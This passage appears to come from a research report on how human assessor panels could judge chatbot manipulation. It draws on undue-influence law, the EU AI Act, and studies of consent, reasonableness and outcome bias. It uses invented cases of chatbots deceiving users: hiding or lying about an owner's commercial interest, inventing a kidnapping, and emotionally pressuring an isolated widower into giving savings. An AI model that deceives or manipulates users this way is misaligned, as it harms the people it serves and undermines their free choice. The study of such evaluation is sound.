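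English courts can set aside a gift or contract if one person obtained it through undue influence over another. The leading modern case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals, mostly about wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Clyde remarked in that case that undue influence is "more easily recognised when found than exhaustively analysed in the abstract". Hill's *Undue Influence* (2025) still lists it among the most prominent cases, along with a Supreme Court decision of June 2025.

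The law firm Reynolds Porter Chamberlain, in *For richer for poorer until debt do us part*, explains that courts distinguish between actual and presumed undue influence. To prove actual influence, the claimant needs evidence of what the other person did, such as threats or improper pressure. For presumed influence, she can instead show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person and that the transaction was clearly to her disadvantage. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls preferred to ask whether the transaction calls for an explanation. If it does, the other side has to show that she acted freely, for example because she took independent advice.

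*Hart v Burbidge* shows why the presumption is useful. According to Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013), a mother transferred money to her daughter and son-in-law to buy a property, which wiped out gifts to her sons in her will. By the time the court considered the case, the mother had died, and nobody had a transcript of her private conversations with her daughter. The court found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her or turned her against her sons, so it had no basis for finding actual influence. It then applied *Etridge*.

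With a chatbot, assessors have the transcript, so they have less need for a presumption about tactics. But a presumption could still help when the record is incomplete, for instance if a user has talked to the same companion chatbot for a year and assessors see only the last conversation. The company could then have to explain the user's change of mind.

English law has not settled whether presumed undue influence is wrong because the claimant did not properly consent or because the defendant behaved badly. In *Etridge*, the House of Lords leaned towards the second view but did not deal directly with a long line of earlier cases based on impaired consent. Assessors may split in the same way, with one passing a conversation because the chatbot was polite throughout and another failing it because the user seemed unable to say no. A form with separate items for the chatbot's conduct and the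 user's freedom to refuse would show this disagreement.

California's definition is more like a rubric. Section 15610.70 of its Welfare and Institutions Code, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 15610.70* (2019), defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that makes someone act, or refrain from acting, by overcoming her free will, and that results in inequity. A court must consider four factors:

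- the victim's vulnerability, for instance through illness, age, emotional distress, isolation or dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known about it
- the influencer's apparent authority, such as that of a relative, carer or lawyer
- the tactics, which may include haste, secrecy, claims of expertise, or making changes at inappropriate times and places
- the equity of the result, including what it cost the victim and how far it departed from what she had intended before

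*Undue Influence*, a training presentation by Quinn and Heisler (2019), stresses that a judge must consider all four factors but can find undue influence without all of them, and that none has more weight than another. However, an unfair result is not enough by itself under FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*.

This limit would make sense for panels too. A move from 35 to 60 would count as evidence under the fourth factor because it departs from the user's earlier view, but an assessor could not fail the conversation just because she disliked the user's new view. The rest of the fourth factor is harder to apply to panels, because judges can compare what a victim gave away with what she received, and someone who changes her opinion of facial recognition has not given anything away.

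### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when certain conditions are met, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

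The phrase "aim or effect" partly avoids the question of whether a chatbot intends anything, since an assessor can look at the effect alone. But some of the question remains, because "purposefully" still qualifies "manipulative". The harm condition is the more important difference from consumer law. Under the FTC's test, a material deception already implies a likely injury, because people who knew the truth would probably have chosen differently. Article 5(1)(a) also requires the harm to be significant.

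A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), concerns AI systems that exploit vulnerability. EPR's summary of the ban lists age, disability and a person's specific social or economic situation as the relevant grounds. This list is shorter than California's and doesn't explicitly include distress or isolation.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets the prohibited practices. Another version is dated 29 July 2025. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory describes the guidelines as non-binding and reports that the Commission expects the ban to help prevent harmful AI-driven advertisements. Privacy World notes that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in the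 real world. A developer could therefore have a panel assess a deliberately manipulative model in the laboratory, but could not assume the exemption applies to a trial on the public.

### How people decide what is reasonable

Several of these tests depend on the word "reasonable", and legal scholars disagree about its meaning. Some think reasonable behaviour is what people commonly do, while others think it is what people ought to do. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested how ordinary people use the word and found that they mix the two meanings.

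In the largest of the three experiments, 217 people answered questions about thirteen quantities that could matter in court, such as the interest rate on a loan. Separate groups estimated the average, ideal and reasonable amounts, and another group imagined being on a jury and estimated the legally reasonable amount. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable amount. The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for eleven of the thirteen items.

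The two smaller experiments used twenty mostly everyday quantities, such as lies told per week, and took the averages and ideals from earlier research. The amount judged reasonable fell between the average and the ideal for 17 items when 48 people answered without any legal context, and for 18 when 59 people imagined a legal setting. Chance alone would put about a third of the items there.

Tobia argues against the possibility that people were thinking only about ideals and compromising between several of them. If they were, their answers would fall on either side of the ideal about equally often, but nearly all fell on the side of the average. The evidence is weaker in the largest experiment when participants received no legal context, because the ideal alone predicted their answers almost as well as the ideal and the average together.

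Jaeger (2021) also found, in four experiments, that people's judgments of whether someone had behaved reasonably depended on what others do, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. In a later review, *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) concludes that the evidence favours a standard between the typical and the ideal over a cost-benefit test or a demanding moral one.

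If assessors treat chatbots in the same way, their standard will shift with what they believe is typical. Suppose they think an ideal chatbot would use a manipulative cue in 2% of its replies and believe the typical chatbot does so in 10%. If they settled halfway, they would tolerate 6%. If the typical rate then rose to 30%, they would tolerate 16%, even though their ideal was still 2%. Tobia's participants judged things like weeks and interest rates, so applying the finding to persuasion is an inference. It would be easy to test by telling half the assessors that most chatbots are pushy and the other half that few are.

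The same mixing could affect how careful assessors expect the participant to be. An ideal user might look up who runs every chatbot she talks to, but most users probably never do. An assessor who has to imagine a "reasonable user" could expect any level of care between these two, and the verdict on a chatbot whose owner is hidden might depend on that choice. Researchers can narrow the choice by stating what the user may be expected to check.

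### Two tests on one conversation

The chatbot in the running example probably fails the deception test. The error rates and the missing boy are real, so any deception lies in the chatbot's silence about who sells the cameras. A user who receives clear figures and a calm explanation is likely to think that the source has nothing to gain, and nothing in the conversation corrects her. A survey could test whether reasonable users would think so. The omission is material because she has said that she discounts advice from people who profit from it.

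The question about the boy's parents, the only manipulative cue in the transcript, plays almost no part in this result.

The same conversation probably passes an undue-influence test. Nothing in it suggests that the user is ill, isolated or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot has some apparent authority because it sounds expert, and keeping quiet about the seller is a kind of secrecy. But it did not rush her, it pressed her only once, and she could have closed the window at any time. She changed her opinion but lost nothing else. An English court would find no threat, no established relationship of trust and no transaction that needs explaining.

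The results reverse in a second invented case. A widower has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year and has almost no other company. It has told him plainly that a camera manufacturer owns it. Late one night, it gives him accurate error rates for the cameras, reminds him that he has nobody else to talk to, and asks him to do this one thing for it. He gives £2,000 of his savings to a campaign for the cameras, which he had never considered doing.

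There is little to object to under the deception test, because the facts are true and he knows about the owner. California's four factors give more grounds for objection, because he is isolated and dependent, the chatbot has a standing in his life that a stranger would lack, the timing is bad, and the result is costly and out of character. An English court might also presume undue influence and expect the company to explain the gift.

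Article 5(1)(a) would give different results again. The first conversation would most likely fall outside the ban despite the deception, because a change of 25 points on a private rating scale is hard to describe as significant harm. The widower's loss of savings could count as significant, but someone would still have to argue that an open emotional appeal is a "purposefully manipulative" technique.

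A panel that applies only one test will therefore miss some conversations that the other would identify. The form could include both tests. However, assessors from the general public may not share the legal view that deception undermines consent, so the deception item needs to state it explicitly.

### The typical person and the actual one

One objection applies to all the tests that use a typical person: they can misjudge the influence on a particular one. Suppose most users do not care who owns a chatbot. A test based on the typical user would then pass the facial recognition conversation, even though this user would have rejected everything in it had she known who owned the chatbot. The panel would be relying on what matters to other users when its task is to judge how her mind changed.

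Judges have made similar complaints. Tobia quotes a dissent in which Justice Breyer of the US Supreme Court wrote that the reasonable-person standard did not require a court to treat a seventeen-year-old as the statistically average person, "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree".

Some legal standards replace the typical person with a typical member of a narrower group, as the FTC does for terminally ill people and the EU Directive does for vulnerable groups. This works well for an advertisement that thousands of people see. But a chatbot can adapt every reply to one user, so its target audience may be that user alone. The relevant person would then be the user, with her own concerns, taking ordinary care. Applying this standard is close to asking what follows from her own values once she has the facts and reasons well.

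Another reply is that influencers are responsible for what they know about the person they are influencing. In its discussion of materiality, the FTC cites the *Restatement of Torts*, an American summary of case law. The *Restatement* treats a fact as material if a reasonable person would find it important, or if the speaker knows that this recipient is likely to, "because of his or her own peculiarities". California's rule goes slightly further, because courts can also consider whether the influencer should have known about a vulnerability. An assessor has an advantage over most judges here, because the transcript contains everything the user typed. It shows whether she had mentioned her distrust before the chatbot withheld its owner's identity, so nobody has to rely on memory.

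The typical-person standard in its current form can also be defended as fair to sellers. A bakery cannot anticipate every confused customer, and the Court of Justice values a "notional, typical consumer" partly because it lets courts judge practices on the same conditions. This argument is strong when a company may have to pay a fine. It is weaker in a study meant only to measure how often a chatbot influences people badly, though it becomes somewhat stronger if a developer uses the verdicts to change the chatbot, because the developer can't do much about an objection that nothing in the conversation revealed.

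None of this settles which personal features should count. Tobia mentions possible features such as age, ability, culture and mental illness, and thinks the choice is difficult on any theory of reasonableness. The replies also don't help if the user never mentions her distrust of interested advice. The chatbot could not have known about it, and the assessors can't know either unless someone asks her.

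## Choosing assessors: lay and expert ideas of manipulation

Two panels can read the same transcript, fill in the same form and reach opposite verdicts, because people differ in what they think manipulation is. Researchers can choose among four kinds of assessor:

- Crowd workers do short online tasks for small payments. They are quick to recruit and probably have more in common with a chatbot's ordinary users than academics do.
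- A representative public sample matches the population on features such as age, sex and education, so its ratings can stand for what the public thinks.
- Trained annotators have practised with a rubric and should apply it consistently.
- Specialists know one subject in depth. An expert on police technology can say whether the chatbot's error rates are right, and a consumer lawyer can say whether its silence about the seller would count as deception. Neither has any special insight into the other's question.

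The choice between crowd workers and a representative sample may matter less than it seems. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Sommers tested scenarios about consent on crowd workers, then put five of them to 231 people from a nationally representative sample. Most people in both groups gave the same kind of answer, and demographic characteristics did not consistently predict their answers. None of the five scenarios involved a political argument, where assessors' own opinions may matter more. The choice between lay people and specialists looks more important, because lay people do not always object to what theorists object to.

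### What people object to as the target

In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) gave American crowd workers short stories that differed only in one or two details, a method called contrastive vignettes. Each person read one story and imagined being its main character.

In the voting story, a man sways you against re-electing the mayor. He either gives reasons or doesn't, and he is either a close friend who shares your worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview you don't know. In the eating story, a local health centre recommends an app, which changes your diet. The app either texts you reasons to eat well or flashes subliminal pictures of healthy food. You either use the centre regularly and are confident that its mission fits your interests, or you have never used it.

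Respondents rated from 1 to 100 how manipulative, objectionable and welcome they would find the influence. The analysis covered 403 people for the voting story and 428 for the eating story. Offering reasons lowered the manipulation rating by about 18 points in the voting story and 22 in the eating story. A source that shared the respondent's outlook lowered it by about 15 and 18 points respectively. In a follow-up with 382 people that tested shared worldview and familiarity separately, shared worldview lowered the rating by about 13 points and familiarity by about 5.

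Niker and colleagues explain the effect of the source as "preauthorisation", in which a person gives someone she trusts privileged access to her decisions and stops checking each piece of advice. This could cause trouble with chatbots, which can appear to share a user's worldview by agreeing with whatever she says. El-Sayed and colleagues list such agreement among the features of persuasive AI that can do harm. A specialist who knows their taxonomy would mark it as a warning sign, while a lay assessor might find the same conversation less manipulative because of the agreement.

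The ratings of "manipulative" and "objectionable" also diverged in places. In the eating story, people rated subliminal pictures from a trusted centre as somewhat less objectionable than reasons from an unfamiliar one, but not as less manipulative. Niker and colleagues treat the three ratings as measures of a single thing, "undueness", because they are correlated. But the correlations between "manipulative" and "objectionable" were 0.62 and 0.55, so each rating leaves 60 to 70% of the variation in the other unexplained. Some of that is noise. The rest probably comes from people who recognised manipulation and did not much mind it, or who minded an influence for some other reason. This is another reason to ask a panel the two questions separately.

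These respondents were judging influence on themselves, whereas an assessor judges influence on someone else. If she imagines herself in the user's place, her rating partly reflects whether she would trust the chatbot, but if she tries to work out what the user trusted, she needs evidence from the transcript. The form should specify which approach to take, since it can affect people's answers. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* reports that people suspect manipulation in different places when they consider their own experiences.

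Niker and colleagues paid people 40 cents for a task built around one short story, and still dropped 158 who finished in under two minutes or took more than fifteen. An assessor has to read a whole conversation, so crowd workers on similar pay would have even more reason to skim.

### Where people expect manipulation

Osman, in *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, asked 399 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US to describe a typical situation in which someone had used psychological research on the unconscious to manipulate behaviour. About 45% described marketing, and about 18% described research, such as psychology experiments. Of the 106 people who mentioned advertising, 45% referred to subliminal messages or something similar. In a later survey, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, 961 people of 46 nationalities described their own experiences.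 Marketing again accounted for 45% of the examples, and politics for only 3%.

Osman then tested how much free choice people think remains in such situations. In the second experiment, 198 people read 16 examples from the first and rated each from 0 to 10 for unconscious influence, free choice, and conscious intention and control. For examples from therapy, which involved hypnosis, they rated unconscious influence 2.1 points higher than free choice. For research, the gap was 1.8 points. For politics, they rated free choice 1.2 points higher than unconscious influence. When 100 people in the UK repeated the task, the results for therapy and research replicated, but the difference for politics shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. The results for marketing are hard to use because the paper describes them inconsistently and the third experiment found no difference.

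In the survey of 961 people, participants believed they had kept some free choice even when someone had manipulated them. A lay assessor may therefore judge that someone was manipulated in a conversation and still chose freely. A theorist who thinks manipulation undermines free choice would find this odd.

Going by these studies, lay people might start by assuming that the user in the facial recognition conversation was free to disagree, because the conversation contains no subliminal messages or hypnosis and looks like an ordinary political argument. This is a guess, since Osman's categories did not include conversations with an AI. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same transcript, described to one as a political discussion and to the other as marketing by a camera company.

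### Lies and valid consent

Lay people and theorists disagree most clearly about deception. On what Sommers calls the canonical view, a person has not validly consented if she agreed because of a lie about a fact that matters to her, since she cannot tell whether what she agreed to fits her values. Libertarian and feminist theorists, who disagree about much else, both hold this view.

Sommers wrote her scenarios so that theorists would find them easy to judge. In each, one person will agree only if a certain condition holds, and the other person knows this and tells an outright lie about whether it does. For example, Marvin is considering ankle surgery but would refuse if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor knows that the insurance will not cover the operation but tells him that it will, and Marvin agrees. Respondents rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 ("not at all")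 to 100 ("very much").

| What the lie concerned | Respondents | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner was married | 100 | 77 |
| Whether insurance would cover surgery | 97 | 67 |
| What police were searching for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Whether a house had termites | 48 | 73 |

In the scenario about the married man, respondents thought that he had wronged the woman by lying to her but that she had still consented. They rated his behaviour at 85 out of 100 for wrongness and his likeability at 13, but only 12% rated her consent below the midpoint.

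One possible explanation is that lay people use "consent" loosely, to mean saying yes. To test this, Sommers asked other respondents whether the person had acted "voluntarily" or had "freely chosen", and the results were similar. In a second test, respondents thought that someone who obtained agreement by lying deserved less punishment than someone who went ahead after a refusal, so they were treating the deceived agreement as partial permission. By contrast, lay people mostly agree with theorists that threats and incapacity invalidate consent.

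Members of the public disagreed, however. About a third of respondents did not rate Marvin's consent above the midpoint. When a man lied about having HIV and infected his partner, the average consent rating was 49, and answers varied widely. Theorists also disagree. Sommers cites the legal scholar Deborah Tuerkheimer, who is willing to accept that a woman can validly consent to sex with a man without knowing that he is married.

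Courts also depart from the canonical view more often than theorists do. Many American jurisdictions let police lie to suspects about the evidence against them, and a federal appeals court found no trespass when reporters posed as patients to enter a clinic with hidden cameras. A panel of judges might therefore be closer to the public's view than a panel of philosophers.

A later paper, *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021), found that lay people's judgments of valid consent depend on whether someone has the capacity to make autonomous decisions, not on whether she used it on that occasion. This suggests that lay assessors may look for the same capacity when they judge manipulation, which is close to the wrong test for a panel. Almost every participant is a competent adult and would pass it, but the assessors need to judge what happened to her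 reasoning in one conversation.

*Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) examines another hypothesis, that lay people think a lie defeats consent if it concerns the core of what someone is agreeing to, but not if it concerns a side issue. In an argument about the cameras, a lie about how often they make mistakes would probably count as core, but a lie about who sells them might seem like a side issue, even to an assessor who had read that this user never trusts advice from people who profit from it.

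Applying these findings to persuasion is an extrapolation, because people do not usually consent to a new belief as they do to surgery. Sommers also left omissions out of her scenarios, but the chatbot in the running example deceives the user only by omission. If lay people treat agreement after an outright lie as valid, they would presumably be at least as likely to do so after an omission.

### Who has the authority to decide

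If lay people and theorists disagree about whether a conversation was manipulative, one response is to say that the theorists are wrong. That response is plausible if manipulation is like rudeness, which the whole public could hardly be mistaken about because it depends on what people take offence at. It is harder to defend if manipulation is like a broken bone, since everyone who looks at an X-ray could misread it. The dispute about assessors is partly about which comparison is closer.

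Experimental philosophers often study concepts by asking lay people for their judgments, as Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen explain in *Experimental Philosophy*. Jongepier and Klenk think this could be useful in research on manipulation, because philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about cases, which may be peculiar to philosophers from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. But they point out that manipulation might be a technical concept that takes some expertise to understand. If it is, we can't learn much about what manipulation is or why it matters by surveying lay people.

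Deferring to experts is difficult because they disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation makes consent invalid, but agree far less about which influences are manipulative. Researchers who recruit five specialists could therefore get five different theories, or a single shared theory if the specialists are colleagues in the same department. Asking the public may not resolve the disagreement either. *Self-Deception*, a study of how ordinary people understand that concept, found competing intuitions among them and cites similar results for other philosophical debates.

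Jongepier and Klenk suggest a way to make progress without defining manipulation. They think it has clear central cases even if its borders are vague, as mountains do. A researcher could include a few central cases among the transcripts, such as the conversation in which the chatbot invents a local kidnapping. If either panel judges that conversation not manipulative, something is wrong with its instructions or its attention. If the panels agree on the central cases and differ on the borderline ones, neither is necessarily mistaken, and the researcher can report both verdicts.

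The choice of assessor can also depend on the purpose of the study. If a company wants to know whether the public would accept how its chatbot argues, members of the public are the better judges, even if their concept of manipulation is untidy. If the question is whether the chatbot used a specific, already defined tactic, a trained annotator is the better choice. Topic experts should check the facts before anyone else rates the conversation. None of these groups can settle whether the influence was right. Sommers says her own surveys show what people think, which may differ from what is morally right. She believes lay views matter anyway, partly because lay people serve on juries and have to decide such cases.

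### One transcript and two panels

Suppose the user asks the chatbot early on whether anyone behind it sells the cameras, and it lies and says no. It then tells her that it cares about privacy too, gives her accurate error rates, and answers her objections politely. She moves from 35 to 60. The third of the form's three items determines the verdict.

1. Did the chatbot say anything false that mattered to her?
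2. Was it wrong to do so?
3. Did she change her mind freely?

Five members of the public and five specialists in consent and consumer law read the transcript and a note about who owns the chatbot. All ten answer yes to the first two items. Four of the lay assessors also answer yes to the third, so the conversation passes with the lay panel. They reason that she is an intelligent adult who read the figures, argued back, and could have stopped at any time. Four of the specialists answer no to the third, so the conversation fails with the specialist panel. They reason that she had a rule about whose advice to trust, and the lie kept her from applying it.

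These numbers are invented, but the lay answers follow the pattern that Sommers found. The panels agree about what the chatbot did and that it was wrong. They disagree only about what a lie does to a person's freedom, and reporting only the two verdicts would make that disagreement look much larger than it is. If the second item had decided the verdict, both panels would have failed the conversation. The choice of item may therefore affect the result more than the choice of assessors.

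A small lay panel may not include anyone who holds the minority view. In the scenario about the married man, 12% of respondents rated consent below the midpoint. If the same share of the public would say that the user did not change her mind freely, a random panel of five would have about a 53% chance (0.88⁵) of including none of them. A larger pool of lay assessors would reveal the minority view, as would adding specialists who hold it.

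Lay assessors can also be stricter than specialists. Suppose a police force openly runs a chatbot that makes an accurate case for the cameras to a user who distrusts the police. Specialists would find no lies or pressure. Lay assessors who imagine themselves in the user's position might still call the conversation manipulative, because the source does not share her outlook.

All of this evidence compares lay people's ratings with what theorists have written. Sommers, for instance, infers that many consent theorists would rate the woman's consent at 0 in the scenario about the married man. A more direct test would have lay people and specialists rate the same dialogues independently. Studies that already collect ratings from both groups, as Akbulut and colleagues did, could publish both groups' ratings for each item.

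### What training teaches

An untrained panel asked to rate manipulation without a definition has to supply its own. Sommers describes a jury in the same position at the entertainer Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault. The jurors asked the judge for the legal definition of consent, and he replied that he could not add to what they already had and that they would decide what consent meant to them. Leaving the term undefined is useful if researchers want to learn what it means to the public, but it makes individual verdicts hard to interpret.

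Instructions reduce the problem by replacing the assessors' concept of manipulation with the researcher's. Osman told participants that the unconscious guides people's actions in ways they cannot explain, then asked for examples. Many people mentioned subliminal advertising, which fits that description well. If Osman had described manipulation as pressure, they might have mentioned pushy salesmen or relatives. Osman acknowledges that a different definition could have produced different examples.

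Training examples can do the same thing less visibly. Suppose a researcher trains assessors on six transcripts. The three she labels "manipulative" all contain emotional stories, and the three she labels "acceptable" contain only statistics. Although the written rubric has no rule against emotion, the assessors may learn to fail any conversation that contains it. They would then probably fail the true story of the missing boy and pass a false error rate. To prevent this, she should include an emotional conversation that passes and an unemotional one that fails, and explain both labels.

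Qualification tests can also shape the result, because they remove people who disagree with the researcher. Suppose assessors must match the researcher's answers on at least eight of ten practice transcripts. In three of the transcripts, a lie leads someone to agree, and the researcher's answer is that none of these three people chose freely. An assessor who shares the common view that people can still consent when they are deceived, but gets the other seven right, scores seven and is excluded. The remaining assessors will mostly agree with each other and with the researcher, but they no longer represent the public.

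Niker and colleagues had a similar problem when they excluded respondents who had misread a story, for instance by thinking that the friend had offered reasons when he had not. They repeated the analysis with these respondents included and found similar results. Panel researchers could also let assessors who fail the test rate the transcripts, and report how including their ratings would change the verdicts.

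Researchers can still train assessors. Someone who has to spot false urgency cues needs to know what counts as one, and researchers who have defined a cue can teach that definition. But it would be a mistake to train people in a particular theory of manipulation and then report that the public found a chatbot manipulative.

Researchers can measure the effect of training by randomly assigning assessors to three groups. One group gets no definition of manipulation, another is taught that it is hidden influence, and the third is taught that it is pressure. All three rate the same transcripts. In the conversation where the chatbot lies about its owner, the hidden-influence group should object most and the pressure group least. If these two groups differ widely, the verdict depends heavily on the definition. The untrained group's ratings come closest to what the public would say on its own.

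## Choosing what assessors see: the effect of knowing the outcome

After choosing the assessors, researchers must decide what each one reads. Suppose the user in the running example, now at 60, votes for the cameras in a local referendum. Two months later, the software wrongly matches her brother with a wanted man, and the police hold him overnight. The error rates the chatbot gave were accurate, and such mistakes are rare. An assessor who learns about the brother may still think worse of the conversation than one who doesn't, even though both read the same transcript.

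### What each item is good for

A file can contain five kinds of material, and each can both help and mislead an assessor.

| Item | What it helps an assessor judge | How it can distort her judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the chatbot said and how the user replied | An excerpt can make either side seem to be in control |
| Ratings before and after | Whether the user's view changed, and by how much | A large shift can make ordinary arguments look like pressure |
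| Hidden instructions | Concealed goals and interests | Innocent remarks can look like tactics |
| Truth of the claims | Whether the chatbot misled her | A false claim can look obviously false, and the user careless for believing it |
| What she later did, and what came of it | Harm, and whether the change lasted | Bad luck can look like bad conduct |

The hardest choice is whether to show assessors the model's hidden instructions. In the DeepMind experiments, even when the model had been told to manipulate, most of its replies about policy contained no manipulative cue. An assessor who had read the instructions might still find cues in those replies. But without the instructions, an assessor of the running example would miss the chatbot's hidden link to the camera company.

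Researchers therefore can't just leave out everything that might distort a judgment. Asking when each item came into existence helps them decide what to show assessors. The chatbot's instructions, its owner's interests and the true error rates were fixed before the user typed anything. The score of 60 and the brother's night in custody came later, so they could not have affected what the chatbot said.

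### Two biases with different causes

Outcome bias is judging a process better or worse because of how things turned out. Hindsight bias is seeing an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, once it is known. An assessor with hindsight bias thinks a wrongful arrest was always likely, so the chatbot should have warned the user. An assessor with outcome bias may accept that the chance was tiny and still rate the conversation lower. Accurate figures about the risk could correct the first assessor but not the second.

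*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. People read about unfamiliar events, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. When Fischhoff told them that an event had ended a certain way, they rated that ending as more likely, whether or not it was the true one. They also changed their view of which details were relevant, and were largely unaware that being told the ending had affected them.

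In a version closer to an assessor's task, people who knew the ending estimated what probability people who didn't know it would give it. Their estimates were too high. An assessor does something similar when she works out what the user could have realised during the conversation.

Attempts to replicate these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, the more recent from 2025. The case for hindsight bias therefore rests more on later studies that used other materials.

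Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the probabilities to show that outcomes affect judgments even when hindsight bias cannot be the reason. In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

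Across seven such pairs, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and lower in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer.

Medical cases leave some room for doubt because a student might suspect that the physician knew more than the description included. Another experiment by Baron and Hershey used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also judged people who refused a gamble more favourably if the gamble would have lost.

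Assessors may not notice when knowing the outcome affects their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. Asking assessors at the end of a study whether the outcome influenced them is therefore a weak check.

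The experiment had only twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

### A flood in Duluth

These biases matter to courts, which judge a defendant's care after an accident by what he should have known before it. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. An operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river in winter.

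Hiring the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. One group acted as a planning committee and used the evidence to decide whether to hire someone. The others acted as jurors and heard almost the same evidence, but in their case the city had already decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told the jurors to use only the information available when the city decided.

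Of the committee members, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Of the jurors, 57.7% found the city liable for not having done so.

A third group also received instructions meant to correct the bias. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. In this group, 56.0% found the city liable, which was almost no improvement. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that jurors may not have done what the judge asked, whereas people in earlier experiments that reduced the bias had to state reasons for other outcomes or list supporting facts. Adding "please ignore what happened later" to a rating form would probably fail too.

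The study is limited because each group had about 25 people and because people are more likely to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. But the jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which fits hindsight bias.

### Which remedies work

Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) give the fullest comparison of remedies in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, which reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She decides it will not flood this year and spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens instead. In one ending, the river stays low and the workers like their kitchens. In the other, a sudden storm floods the lodgings, and a worker and his two children die.

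People who read the fatal ending thought a flood had been more likely. They also rated the farmer as more negligent and more deserving of blame and punishment. Their view of the risk statistically mediated the effect on blame. They thought she had less reason to expect a dry year, so they saw her as more negligent and blamed her more.

Kneer and Skoczeń then varied what participants saw. The table shows the difference between the two endings in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

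| What participants saw | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Both endings, side by side | Very small | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| One ending, after first estimating the risk | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Two possible endings, then which one happened | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, with an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.28, not significant | 0.38 | 0.63 |

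The side-by-side comparison lets people apply their own standard. About 80% rated the lucky and unlucky farmers as equally negligent, so most did not think the outcome should matter to negligence. Only 49%, however, thought the two deserved the same punishment. A panel may likewise take the outcome into account if its form asks whether the company should pay a penalty. The outcome could reasonably affect that answer, but not the judgment of whether the chatbot argued fairly.

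Having people estimate the risk before they learn the outcome was the disappointing remedy. When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the results with those of a second story, about a driver who speeds through a crossing, estimating first had significantly reduced the outcome's effect on only two of six measures, and not on negligence or blame. In a panel study, learning the outcome can therefore still affect how assessors rate a transcript, even if they have already rated it without knowing the outcome.

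Showing people an alternative ending worked better. Kneer and Skoczeń wrote one out, whereas Kamin and Rachlinski's judge had only asked jurors to imagine one. The expert's estimate worked best on most measures. When the expert told participants that the chance of a flood had been 5%, their ratings of risk and negligence no longer differed significantly between endings, though more than half of them still put the risk above 5%.

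If assessors have to know about the brother's arrest, the file could therefore state how often the software causes a wrongful arrest and describe an equally possible ending in which nobody was stopped. This extrapolates from floods and traffic, where the risk is a single number, but nobody can give an assessor the exact probability that a conversation will leave someone worse off.

### When an outcome is evidence

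The effect of knowing an outcome is not necessarily a bias. If a bridge collapses, people reasonably suspect bad engineering before they have seen any plans. Nobes et al. (2023) found that worse outcomes increase blame mainly because people see the person responsible as more negligent, and discussed whether this is hindsight bias or a more rational updating of moral judgments.

A small calculation shows how such updating could work. Suppose that 20% of the conversations in a batch are manipulative. Of the participants in those, 10% later regret how they voted, compared with 5% of the others. An assessor who has not read the transcript learns that a participant regrets her vote. The chance that the conversation was manipulative is now

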